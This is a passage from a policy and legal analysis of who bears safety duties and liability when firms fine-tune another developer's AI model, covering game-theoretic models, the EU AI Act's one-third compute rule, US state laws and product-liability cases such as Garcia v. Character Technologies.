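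A floor of 1 on the fine-tuner alone also doubles safety, so rules aimed at fine-tuners backfire only when they are weak. But the developer then does just enough to keep the fine-tuner from giving up, and takes all the profit. A floor on the developer alone can't backfire in this game, but it raises safety less, and the developer loses a third of its profit. Developers would probably oppose such a rule, and fine-tuners would probably support it.

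### If fine-tuners can add safety cheaply

So far, safety work has cost both firms the same. The paper doesn't work out what happens in this example when it is much cheaper or more expensive for the fine-tuner, but its formulas give these results:

| Fine-tuner's cost (c₁) | Safety without a rule | Fine-tuner's share of it | Lowest floor that backfires | Largest fall in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
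| 0.1 | 2.75 | 91% | 2.625 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.375 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.275 | 9% | 0.16 | 42% |

When the fine-tuner's cost is 0.1, it adds 2.5 units of safety to the developer's 0.25. The developer can still withdraw its whole contribution, but this matters much less. If cheap customisation also made safety work cheap, a rule aimed only at fine-tuners would therefore be fairly low-risk.

It probably doesn't. The diet-coaching firm can change its model's tone for about $150, but having a dietitian read the answers to a thorough safety test would cost roughly $13,000. The firm also knows little about how the developer made the model cautious. For many small firms, the last row of the table may be more realistic than the first.

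Cheap safety work also makes it harder to design a rule that benefits both firms. With c₁ at 0.1, floors of 0.5 and 5.5 would double safety but cut the fine-tuner's profit from 0.75 to 0.25 unless the firms changed the split. Floors of 0.5 and 3.25 would raise both firms' profits but increase safety by only 18%. A regulator would need to know both firms' costs to find such floors, and regulators rarely have that information.

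### How the developer gets paid

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that supplies several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the developer can reduce accidents by training the model on more safety data. In this setting, a minimum safety requirement for the firms never lowers the developer's safety investment, and it has no effect if the firms already exceed it.

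The results most likely differ because the firms agree on payment at different times. In Laufer and colleagues' game, they agree on shares of revenue before anyone invests, and the developer bears none of the fine-tuner's costs. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. If it leaves more safety work to its customers, its AI model is worth less to them and it gets lower fees.

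With the same change, a floor no longer backfires in the even-split example. Suppose the firms wait until the developer has built its model, then agree on a fixed payment that divides the remaining profit equally. The developer invests 0.25, and the fine-tuner adds 0.5 because it now keeps all the revenue from any improvement it makes. The product reaches 0.75, and a floor at or below that level changes neither firm's choice.

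A large customer can inspect a finished model and negotiate a price, as in Tsoy's model. A small firm usually pays a listed price per token, so its bill rises with use but doesn't depend on what it spends on safety. This is closer to a revenue share, so safety rules are probably more likely to backfire where many small firms rent access to one developer's model. Competition between developers would reduce this risk, because a fine-tuner could switch to a safer model. However, Laufer and colleagues' game and Tsoy's main model each include only one developer.

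In Laufer and colleagues' game, a developer that releases open weights and earns nothing from the fine-tuned product has no reason to invest in safety, with or without a rule. In practice, developers such as Moonshot do some safety work on models they give away, presumably to protect their reputation or satisfy regulators. A weak rule on fine-tuners wouldn't obviously weaken those motives.

Tsoy gives another reason to place some duties on developers. A developer's safety work can help all its customers, but its fees recover only part of the benefit. Customers might together be willing to pay for more of this work, but each negotiates separately. For example, publishing the effects of warmth training would help every firm that builds a friendly assistant, but no single customer has much reason to pay for it. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement for the developer never reduces overall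 safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophic risks, and assume that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

### When fine-tuning makes a model less safe

In both models, fine-tuning can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues concede in a footnote to the revised version of their paper that fine-tuning for performance can reduce safety, and they leave the problem to later research. This is a serious gap when the fine-tuning is a cheap change of tone, because experiments have found that training language models to be warmer makes them less accurate and that even ordinary training can undo a safeguard.

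Suppose that, in the even-split example, fine-tuning destroys half of the base model's safety before the fine-tuner adds any of its own. The developer's work then adds half as much safety to the product, so without a rule the developer invests 0.125 instead of 0.25, and the product's safety reaches only 0.31. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5 would raise the product's safety to 0.50, compared with 0.75 if all of the base model's safety had survived. Testing the base model alone would overstate the product's safety, so the regulator would also have to test the finished product or measure how much of the base model's safety remains after typical fine-tuning.

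The game also assumes that everyone can see how safe the product is. The diet-coaching firm didn't know that its training had made the model less careful, and a rule requiring "adequate safety" wouldn't have helped it find out. A rule requiring it to compare the model's answers to questions about fasting before and after the training would have been more useful. Laufer stresses in the Fast Company Middle East article that the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or taxes.

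### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues compare the practical options for a government. It could regulate fine-tuners directly, require base developers to guard against harmful modifications, rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (which lets injured people claim compensation), or combine these approaches.

Regulating fine-tuners directly would let the authorities act against a dangerous modified model without waiting for its base developer. Well-meaning fine-tuners would also know their duties, which might include registering, updating the developer's documentation, testing the modified model, replacing weakened safeguards or reporting accidents. Some duties could build on the developer's work. If the developer had produced a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the fine-tuner might only have to show that the case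 still held after the changes.

The main objection to safety rules for fine-tuners is that there are so many fine-tuners. Compliance costs are hardest for small firms to bear, so some would leave the market and it could become more concentrated. Others might ignore the rules, expecting no one to check. There may be too few experts to prepare or review safety cases for so many firms. A fine-tuner that can't inspect the base model may also be unable to find the problem that the law would require it to fix.

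A threshold could limit the rules to fewer firms, but it might exclude the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues list possible criteria such as the number of employees or the amount of computing used for the modification. Either would probably exempt the diet-coaching firm, and would be far more likely to cover Cursor's Composer 2. A computing threshold makes sense for catching large gains in capability, but it would miss modifications that take little computing and make a model careless.

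The second option regulates base developers, which are fewer in number and usually have more money and expertise. A base developer might have to test how others could modify its model, check who its fine-tuning customers are, watch for prohibited training and cut off offenders. It might also have to leave a safety margin for likely modifications and tell fine-tuners about the model's weaknesses. Many developers already do some of this, so the law could make existing practice the minimum for all.

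However, the authorities might then have no power over a fine-tuner that caused harm. A developer could also exploit the gap by setting up a separate company to do training that the developer wasn't allowed to do. Developers worried about penalties might forbid useful modifications or keep customers' conversations for longer than they should. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service, whatever the reason, shows that a developer can avoid the problem by refusing access. Many of the duties are also impractical once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

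Relying on guidance and tort law would avoid a large new system of rules. A government can try out requirements as guidance before making them compulsory, and courts may refer to that guidance when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care. Tort law can deal with dangers that rule-makers did not foresee. But small firms may never read the guidance, and tort law changes slowly. An injured user may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, or which firm caused it.

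### Which rules should come first

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both base developers and fine-tuners straight away. Regulation of base developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Meanwhile, governments should investigate whether modified models are causing harm, and regulate some fine-tuners if the other measures are not enough.

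Their tentative proposal would cover a fine-tuner only if the base model was already regulated and the fine-tuner had reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Knowingly making a significant change to the safeguards would count as such a reason, and a warning from the base developer could too. Fine-tuners that met these conditions would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

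This order largely avoids the backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game, because the developer already has duties before any fine-tuner does. It is also sensible given how little evidence there is of harm from modified models. But verified cases are scarce partly because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification, so waiting for more evidence could delay the rules meant to prevent such injuries.

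The diet-coaching firm would probably fall outside the proposal. It didn't mean to weaken any safeguard, and one firm's bad advice about fasting may not count as an unacceptable risk in a law aimed at the most powerful models. Requiring the developer to publish what it knows about the effects of fine-tuning would help more, and would also make it harder for the firm to claim afterwards that the danger was unforeseeable.

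A modest testing duty on fine-tuners seems justified for products that give health advice, even before there is a long record of injuries. The duty should depend on what the product does, not on how much computing the firm used. To keep the cost manageable for a firm of twelve people, the base developer, which knows the original model best, could supply a standard set of test questions and that model's results. The fine-tuner, which knows its own users best, would then add questions about them and check the answers.

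## When the law treats a fine-tuner as a model's provider

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. A company that fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test based mainly on how much computation the fine-tuner used.

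### The one-third rule

In the Commission's view, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is the range of tasks a model can handle, and systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is

M > B / 3

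where M is the computing that went into the modification and B is the computing that went into the original model.

Both amounts are roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. If the fine-tuner trains all of the same model, the parameters cancel out and the rule depends only on the amounts of data. For Kimi K2, which Moonshot pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same examples take more computing to learn on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat people who fine-tune large models more strictly.

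The one-third threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Anything the developer does to a model after pretraining begins counts as work on the same model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that earlier working documents would have applied the threshold to the original developer too. Under the final version, Moonshot could have done all of Composer 2's training itself without legally creating a new model.

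With hosted fine-tuning, it can be unclear which company modified the model. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. A customer who trains a model through the developer's own service may therefore never become a provider, because the developer keeps the weights. But according to a statement from Moonshot quoted by Willison (2026), Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on a platform run by Fireworks, a separate company. It is therefore hard to argue that Moonshot, the model's developer, was the one that modified it.

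Below the compute threshold, the original provider seems to stay responsible for the model, even though it had no part in the changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines this way, with an exception if the fine-tuner places the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. The exception probably doesn't cover every branded app, because the guidelines treat supplying a model and building one into a product as different activities. An FAQ from the European Commission also says that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

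The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can revise them as the technology changes, though the version on its website is still the one from 18 July 2025. The EU amended the Act itself in July 2026. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment didn't roll back anything already in force, which includes the duties of model providers.

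### If the original computing is unknown

Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. A fine-tuner that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses one of two fixed thresholds instead:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations if it doesn't

These are a third of the levels at which the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk (10²⁵) and that it is general-purpose (10²³).

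The fixed thresholds can be much lower than a third of the compute used to train the base model. For Kimi K2, a third of pretraining compute is about 10²⁴ operations, 30 times the lower fixed threshold. A fine-tuner can therefore be treated as a provider just because the base model's developer did not disclose how much compute it used.

Harvey's legal model Tenet may be an example, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used to train the base model, Kimi K3. Harvey used about 216,000 B300 chip-hours to train Tenet. If the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, that is about 4 × 10²³ operations, more than ten times the lower threshold but only about an eighth of the higher one. Harvey probably isn't a provider, because K3 is much larger than K2.5 and very likely took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But a company in this position needs either a reasonable estimate of the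 base model's training compute or help from the base developer.

### What a new provider has to do

A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has ordinary duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data, but it doesn't have to reconstruct how somebody else pretrained the model. A fine-tuner based outside the EU also needs a representative in the EU.

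The duties are much heavier for a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If a fine-tuner exceeds the one-third threshold on such a model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk, arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

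The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission prefers to hold technical discussions with companies before using its formal powers.

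The Commission started using those powers quickly. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the recipients, so it isn't clear whether any of them were fine-tuners. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), so its attention seems to be on the largest base developers.

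### The diet coach and Composer 2

The diet coach is far below the one-third threshold. Its training run took about a millionth of the computing that went into Kimi K2, so the firm would have to repeat the run roughly 340,000 times to reach a third. At $150 a run, that would cost over $50 million. Yet the coach may answer questions about fasting quite differently from the original model.

Cursor used about three times as much computing to train Composer 2 as went into the base model, or nine times the threshold, according to the shares that Cursor's Lee Robinson gave, which Digital Applied (2026) also quotes. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share was 85%, which puts its computing at 17 times the threshold.

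Robinson wasn't making a legal calculation, and for a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Cursor relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to generate attempts, and it's debatable how much of that counts. But almost 90% of Cursor's computing would have to be excluded for Composer 2 to fall below the threshold.

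Composer 2 may also have passed the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A company that starts from existing weights has to count the computing used to produce them. Moonshot's pretraining for Kimi K2.5 took roughly 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and adding Cursor's training, estimated at three times as much, brings the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵. The estimate is rough, but Cursor's training alone would exceed the threshold even if it were 40% smaller than estimated.

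Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2 is less capable than the most advanced models. It could point out that Composer 2 trailed GPT-5.4 even on Cursor's own programming test. The heavier duties would still apply while the Commission considered the argument.

All this assumes that a programming model is general-purpose. As a starting point, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language (the Commission counts code as text). Composer 2 meets both conditions. The Commission makes an exception for models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or predicting the weather.

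Cursor's best argument for the exception is that it chose training data for programming and built the model for one product. But Composer 2 began as Kimi, a general model, and programming requires it to follow instructions in English, plan long tasks and use tools. It very likely kept many of Kimi's other abilities. The exception depends on what a model can do, so marketing Composer 2 only to programmers wouldn't qualify it. Cursor would have a stronger case if tests showed that the model had become incompetent at most other work.

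Based on the available figures, Cursor is probably a provider. Offering the model only inside its own product wouldn't change this, because under the guidelines, a company that builds its own model into its own product has placed that model on the market.

### Duties for the finished product

The AI Act regulates AI systems, the finished products that people use, separately from general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's article on scope lists the providers of each separately. The diet-coaching firm is the provider of the coach, though not of its base model.

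Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This applies to the diet coach however little computing power the firm used. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. A firm that deliberately trained its coach to exploit users' shame about their weight could breach this ban, but the ban probably isn't aimed at careless praise for a long fast.

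National authorities enforce these rules for the diet coach because different companies supply the model and the product. When one company supplies both, the AI Office enforces them. So if Cursor counts as Composer 2's provider, it has to deal with the AI Office about its product as well as its model.

Stricter duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical records, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment, but not ordinary diet coaching. A diet coach that calculated insulin doses would probably count as a medical device and could be high-risk under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws.

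These duties don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed many of them, by 16 months to December 2027 for Annex III uses and by 12 months to August 2028 for Annex I products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the AI Act wouldn't require even the insulin coach to meet its high-risk standards, though medical-device law would still apply.

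The firm may also get less information from its base developer than it needs. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the model has systemic risk. A small firm that downloads an open model without systemic risk may therefore have no right to be told how the model's safeguards work. If the exemption doesn't apply and the developer withholds the information, the firm can report the developer through a channel that the AI Office set up in 2026.

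The Act's rules for model providers and ordinary chatbots don't require the diet-coaching firm to compare the model's answers about fasting before and after fine-tuning. The firm can comply with both sets of rules and still offer a coach that gives dangerous advice.

### American laws

American laws on advanced AI use fixed thresholds that only the most expensive training reaches. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, had one for fine-tuning. A company would have become the developer of a modified model if it spent over $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the original model also had to have cost over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations.

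For the smallest models covered, the fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the original computing, close to the EU's threshold of one third. But it was a fixed amount of computing, so for a model trained with ten times as much, it would have been only 3%. Below the threshold, the original developer stayed responsible and also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified versions. Developers of open-weight models objected that they couldn't control what others did with the weights.

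Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. To count as a "frontier developer", a company must itself have used, or plan to use, that much computing. On the most natural reading, a company that adds a little training to another developer's frontier model isn't covered. The original developer must publish a new report if it releases a substantially modified version of its own model.

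New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, goes further. It would count anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system as a developer, with no separate threshold for the computing power used in the modification. This could cover a cheap but dangerous change to a frontier model, but it would also leave many fine-tuners unsure whether their changes were substantial.

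The table applies these rules to the two examples, using the rough estimates above.

| Rule | Diet coach | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Not a model provider | Provider, if the model is general-purpose |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered: base model too small |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered: about a quarter of the threshold |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not covered, if the base model is below 10²⁶ operations | Not covered: about a quarter of the threshold |

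The larger model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI would take roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, well above California's threshold. But the companies are training it from scratch, so they would be ordinary developers rather than fine-tuners.

### Whether computing is the right measure

A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, so it knows in advance whether it will need to write documentation or appoint a representative. The EU guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in the estimate, and the figures are usually easy to get from token counts or rental bills. A high threshold also spares small firms these duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the threshold and says the rule is mainly a preparation for larger ones.

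The amount of computing used is also a reasonable guide to big gains in ability, such as Composer 2's in programming, though the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It's a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Betley and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both changed how models behave with only a few thousand examples, which took far less than a third of the computing used to train the original models.

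The Commission's reason for the line is also weaker than it looks, because an original developer that can't foresee the effects of a very large modification may not foresee those of a small one either. Moonshot, for example, has no way to know which of the thousands of possible small datasets will make its model give careless answers about fasting.

Another problem is that several companies could modify the same model in turn. If three companies each added 30% of the computing originally used to train it, they would together nearly double the total, but none of them would exceed the threshold.

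One alternative is to test whether a modification has changed the model's risk. The guidelines leave some room for this, because the underlying criterion is whether the change is significant, and the computing figure is only an indication of that. If somebody spent $100 removing the safeguards from an advanced open-weight model, the Commission could argue that this significantly increased the model's systemic risk and made the person a provider. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, because the wording of the FAQ points the other way. A person who wants a dangerous model is also unlikely to notify the Commission after making one.

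Testing every fine-tuner's model to decide who is responsible would be expensive and unpredictable. Suppose a law made a firm responsible if its model's error rate rose by at least five percentage points. If the true rate stayed at 10%, two separate tests of fifty questions each, one before training and one after, would still show such a rise by chance about a fifth of the time. A test large enough to avoid this would cost the diet-coaching firm far more than the training did. The firm also wouldn't know whether it was responsible until it had finished training.

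The computing threshold seems worth keeping for deciding who must document a model and manage its systemic risk. It needs a clear exception for anyone who knowingly removes the safeguards from a highly capable model, much as Williams and colleagues propose. Rules for the finished product are a better way to deal with careless advice from an ordinary chatbot, because they would apply equally to a firm that changed the coach's behaviour with a written instruction instead of training.

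## Who is liable when a fine-tuned model causes injury

The diet-coaching firm can comply with every rule in the AI Act and still owe money to the user who was hurt. A regulatory duty sets out in advance what a firm must do, and an authority enforces it with orders and fines, none of which are paid to the user. Liability is a debt to the injured person, who usually has to bring a claim and prove it.

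Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Compliance helps the firm much less, because it is a full defence only if following the law made the product dangerous.

### Defects, components and modifications

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Manufacturers must compensate people for injuries from defective products even if they took every reasonable care. The Directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss.

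A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. A court considers how the firm presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its particular users need. Some users of a dieting app will predictably plan long fasts, and some will have eating disorders. A warning in the terms of use wouldn't free the firm from liability, because listing an unsafe product's possible dangers doesn't make it safe.

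A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it. A base model inside an app fits this definition, even if a downloaded file of weights might not count as a product by itself.

A change to a product already on the market is a substantial modification if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. This test applies where product safety law has no test of its own. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has a very similar test.

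### Where the new rules apply

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original date.

Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, courts will probably have to keep using the old national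 law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The national laws also differ a little. Most countries let a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft doesn't (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

An older product can come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies it. If the firm launched its coach in November 2026 and retrained it in January 2027 in a way that increased the risk, the retrained coach would count as a new product.

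### Whether bad advice counts as a defective product

The Directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and explicitly includes AI systems. But it doesn't treat information as a product, so it may not cover the injury caused by the diet coach's advice.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The firm could argue that its coach, like the newspaper, only gave someone bad information.

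The argument is probably weaker for a chatbot, because the newspaper printed a fixed text, while the coach produces its answers by running software that the firm trained and chose to offer. The European Parliament and Council also state that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Courts haven't yet had a chance to decide the point under the new rules.

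### The firm's liability as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name. The firm did both with the coach, so it can't avoid liability by showing that it changed the base model only slightly. It is also liable for any defective component it built into the coach.

The base developer is liable too if its model was defective and made the coach defective. The user can then claim the full amount from either company (joint and several liability). The company that pays can try to recover some of the money from the other under national law (a right of recourse).

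No contract between the two companies can reduce what the user is owed. A manufacturer can, however, agree in advance not to seek recourse against a small company that supplies it with software. This rule protects small suppliers, but here the small company is the customer. The rule could help the firm as the supplier if a large health insurer put the coach inside its own app. Freeman and colleagues note that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the rule, in Germany's case because ordinary contract law was thought to be enough.

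The Directive also leaves other national claims in place, such as negligence. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove in AI cases. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

### Can 5,000 conversations be a substantial modification?

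Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification even if the firm's training run was far too small to make it a model provider under the AI Act, because the definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention computing power or the amount of training data.

The diet coach probably meets the risk condition, because similar training made the models in the warmth experiment less accurate on medical questions. The firm also changed the model's purpose by turning a general assistant into a health coach for weight loss.

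It is uncertain whether the base developer foresaw the change. Many developers promote their models as a starting point for fine-tuning. If the developer's risk assessment covered firms training the model to be friendly and using it for health advice, doing so might not count as a substantial modification. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the fine-tuner had created a new product.

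The user would hardly notice the difference, because the firm is the coach's manufacturer anyway. The question matters more to a company that only modifies and resells another company's product. Such a company is not liable if it can prove that the defect is in a part its modification didn't affect.

This defence makes sense for a refurbished washing machine with a new door and a faulty old motor. It is much harder to apply to a neural network, because an adapter can affect the model's answers on any subject. To use the defence, a fine-tuner would probably have to show that the original model gave the same dangerous answer.

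### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a firm builds such software into a commercial product, the firm, not the developer, is liable for the software's defects. A user injured by a diet coach built on a university's model might therefore be able to sue only the twelve-person firm.

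Companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba will find it harder to qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Parliament and Council describe open-source software as software with openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models come without their training code, and some licences restrict large commercial users. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its cloud service is also arguably engaged in a commercial activity. Januschewsky, a software developer who isn't certain of the law, takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website.

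An injured user may also have trouble suing a developer outside the EU. The Directive lets the user claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one.

A base developer that hosts fine-tuning is more exposed to liability than one that publishes weights. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after its product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes authorising the modification or being able to update the product. A host that trains a customer's model on its own servers seems both to authorise the modification and to be able to update the model.

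The host could still use a separate defence for component makers, arguing that the defect came from the coach's design or the firm's instructions. This argument would be reasonable if the firm chose the conversations and the host only ran the training.

Control is harder to establish for open weights because the developer can't update a copy that someone has downloaded. The European Parliament and Council also explain that a manufacturer doesn't consent to somebody adding a component just by making this technically possible or not forbidding it. But a court might treat a licence that expressly allows changes as consent.

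### Negligence and component parts in American law

American liability law comes mainly from the states and their courts. To win a negligence claim, the user has to prove that the firm owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. A well-known test from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, is that a precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

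where B is its cost, P is how much it lowers the probability of an injury, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a serious injury costs $500,000. The before-and-after comparison on fifty fasting questions would cost about $640 in a dietitian's time. That is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of one such injury by more than about 0.13 percentage points. The thorough $13,000 test would have to lower it by 2.6 points. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it suggests that the firm would struggle to justify skipping the short comparison.

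The user could also bring a product liability claim. In many states, a user who claims that the design was faulty must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The firm could have had a second, unmodified model check the coach's answers at little cost. The availability of this check would be strong evidence if the user could show that it would have caught the advice about fasting.

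The component-parts doctrine limits claims against suppliers. In the version many courts follow, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A company that sells a general-purpose part doesn't have to investigate every product its customers might make. This favours a base developer whose model thousands of firms have downloaded.

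New York's highest court has ruled on modified products in two relevant cases. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine. The court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for a design defect that the factory had created. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the dangers of foreseeable modifications, even if it isn't liable for the design.

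By analogy, a base developer might not be liable every time a firm trains away its model's safeguards, but it might have to warn firms that ordinary fine-tuning can do this. The analogy is imperfect because the factory could see the hole in the gate, while a fine-tuner may not realise that the safeguards are gone.

### Google's role in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the American case closest to a claim against a base developer. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models before starting it. Garcia alleged that the technology behind the app had been developed at Google.

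In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A federal appeals court drew the same distinction in 1991, when it held that the publisher of a mushroom guide wasn't liable under product liability law to readers who became seriously ill after relying on it.

Conway left open whether a chatbot's words are speech under the First Amendment, saying that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that they were (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*). The diet-coaching firm could face the same dispute, so its user would do better to base a claim on the missing tests and filters than on the coach's statements about fasting.

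The judge let the claim against Google proceed under the component-parts doctrine, finding it plausible, on the facts alleged, that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge also let proceed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI. Hilbert stresses that Google remained a defendant, although it had no direct part in deploying the app, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks.

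At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. In January 2026, before a jury had tested the allegations, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not make public.

The ruling gives plaintiffs limited help against a typical base developer, because Google allegedly had close ties to one company and its app, while the base developer in the diet coach example had never heard of the firm that made the coach. Fireworks, which worked with Harvey to train Harvey's legal model, would be a better match. A supplier that helps design a customer's training is much closer to "substantial participation" than one that only publishes weights.

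### California's case against OpenAI and the AI LEAD Act

*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify what care a base developer must take. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lawsuit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

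These are only allegations, and they concern OpenAI's own conduct rather than another firm's fine-tuning. The plaintiff is a state, not an injured user. A ruling on adequate safeguards could still help later plaintiffs show what a careful developer should do, but it would be much less useful for deciding how to divide liability between a developer and its customers.

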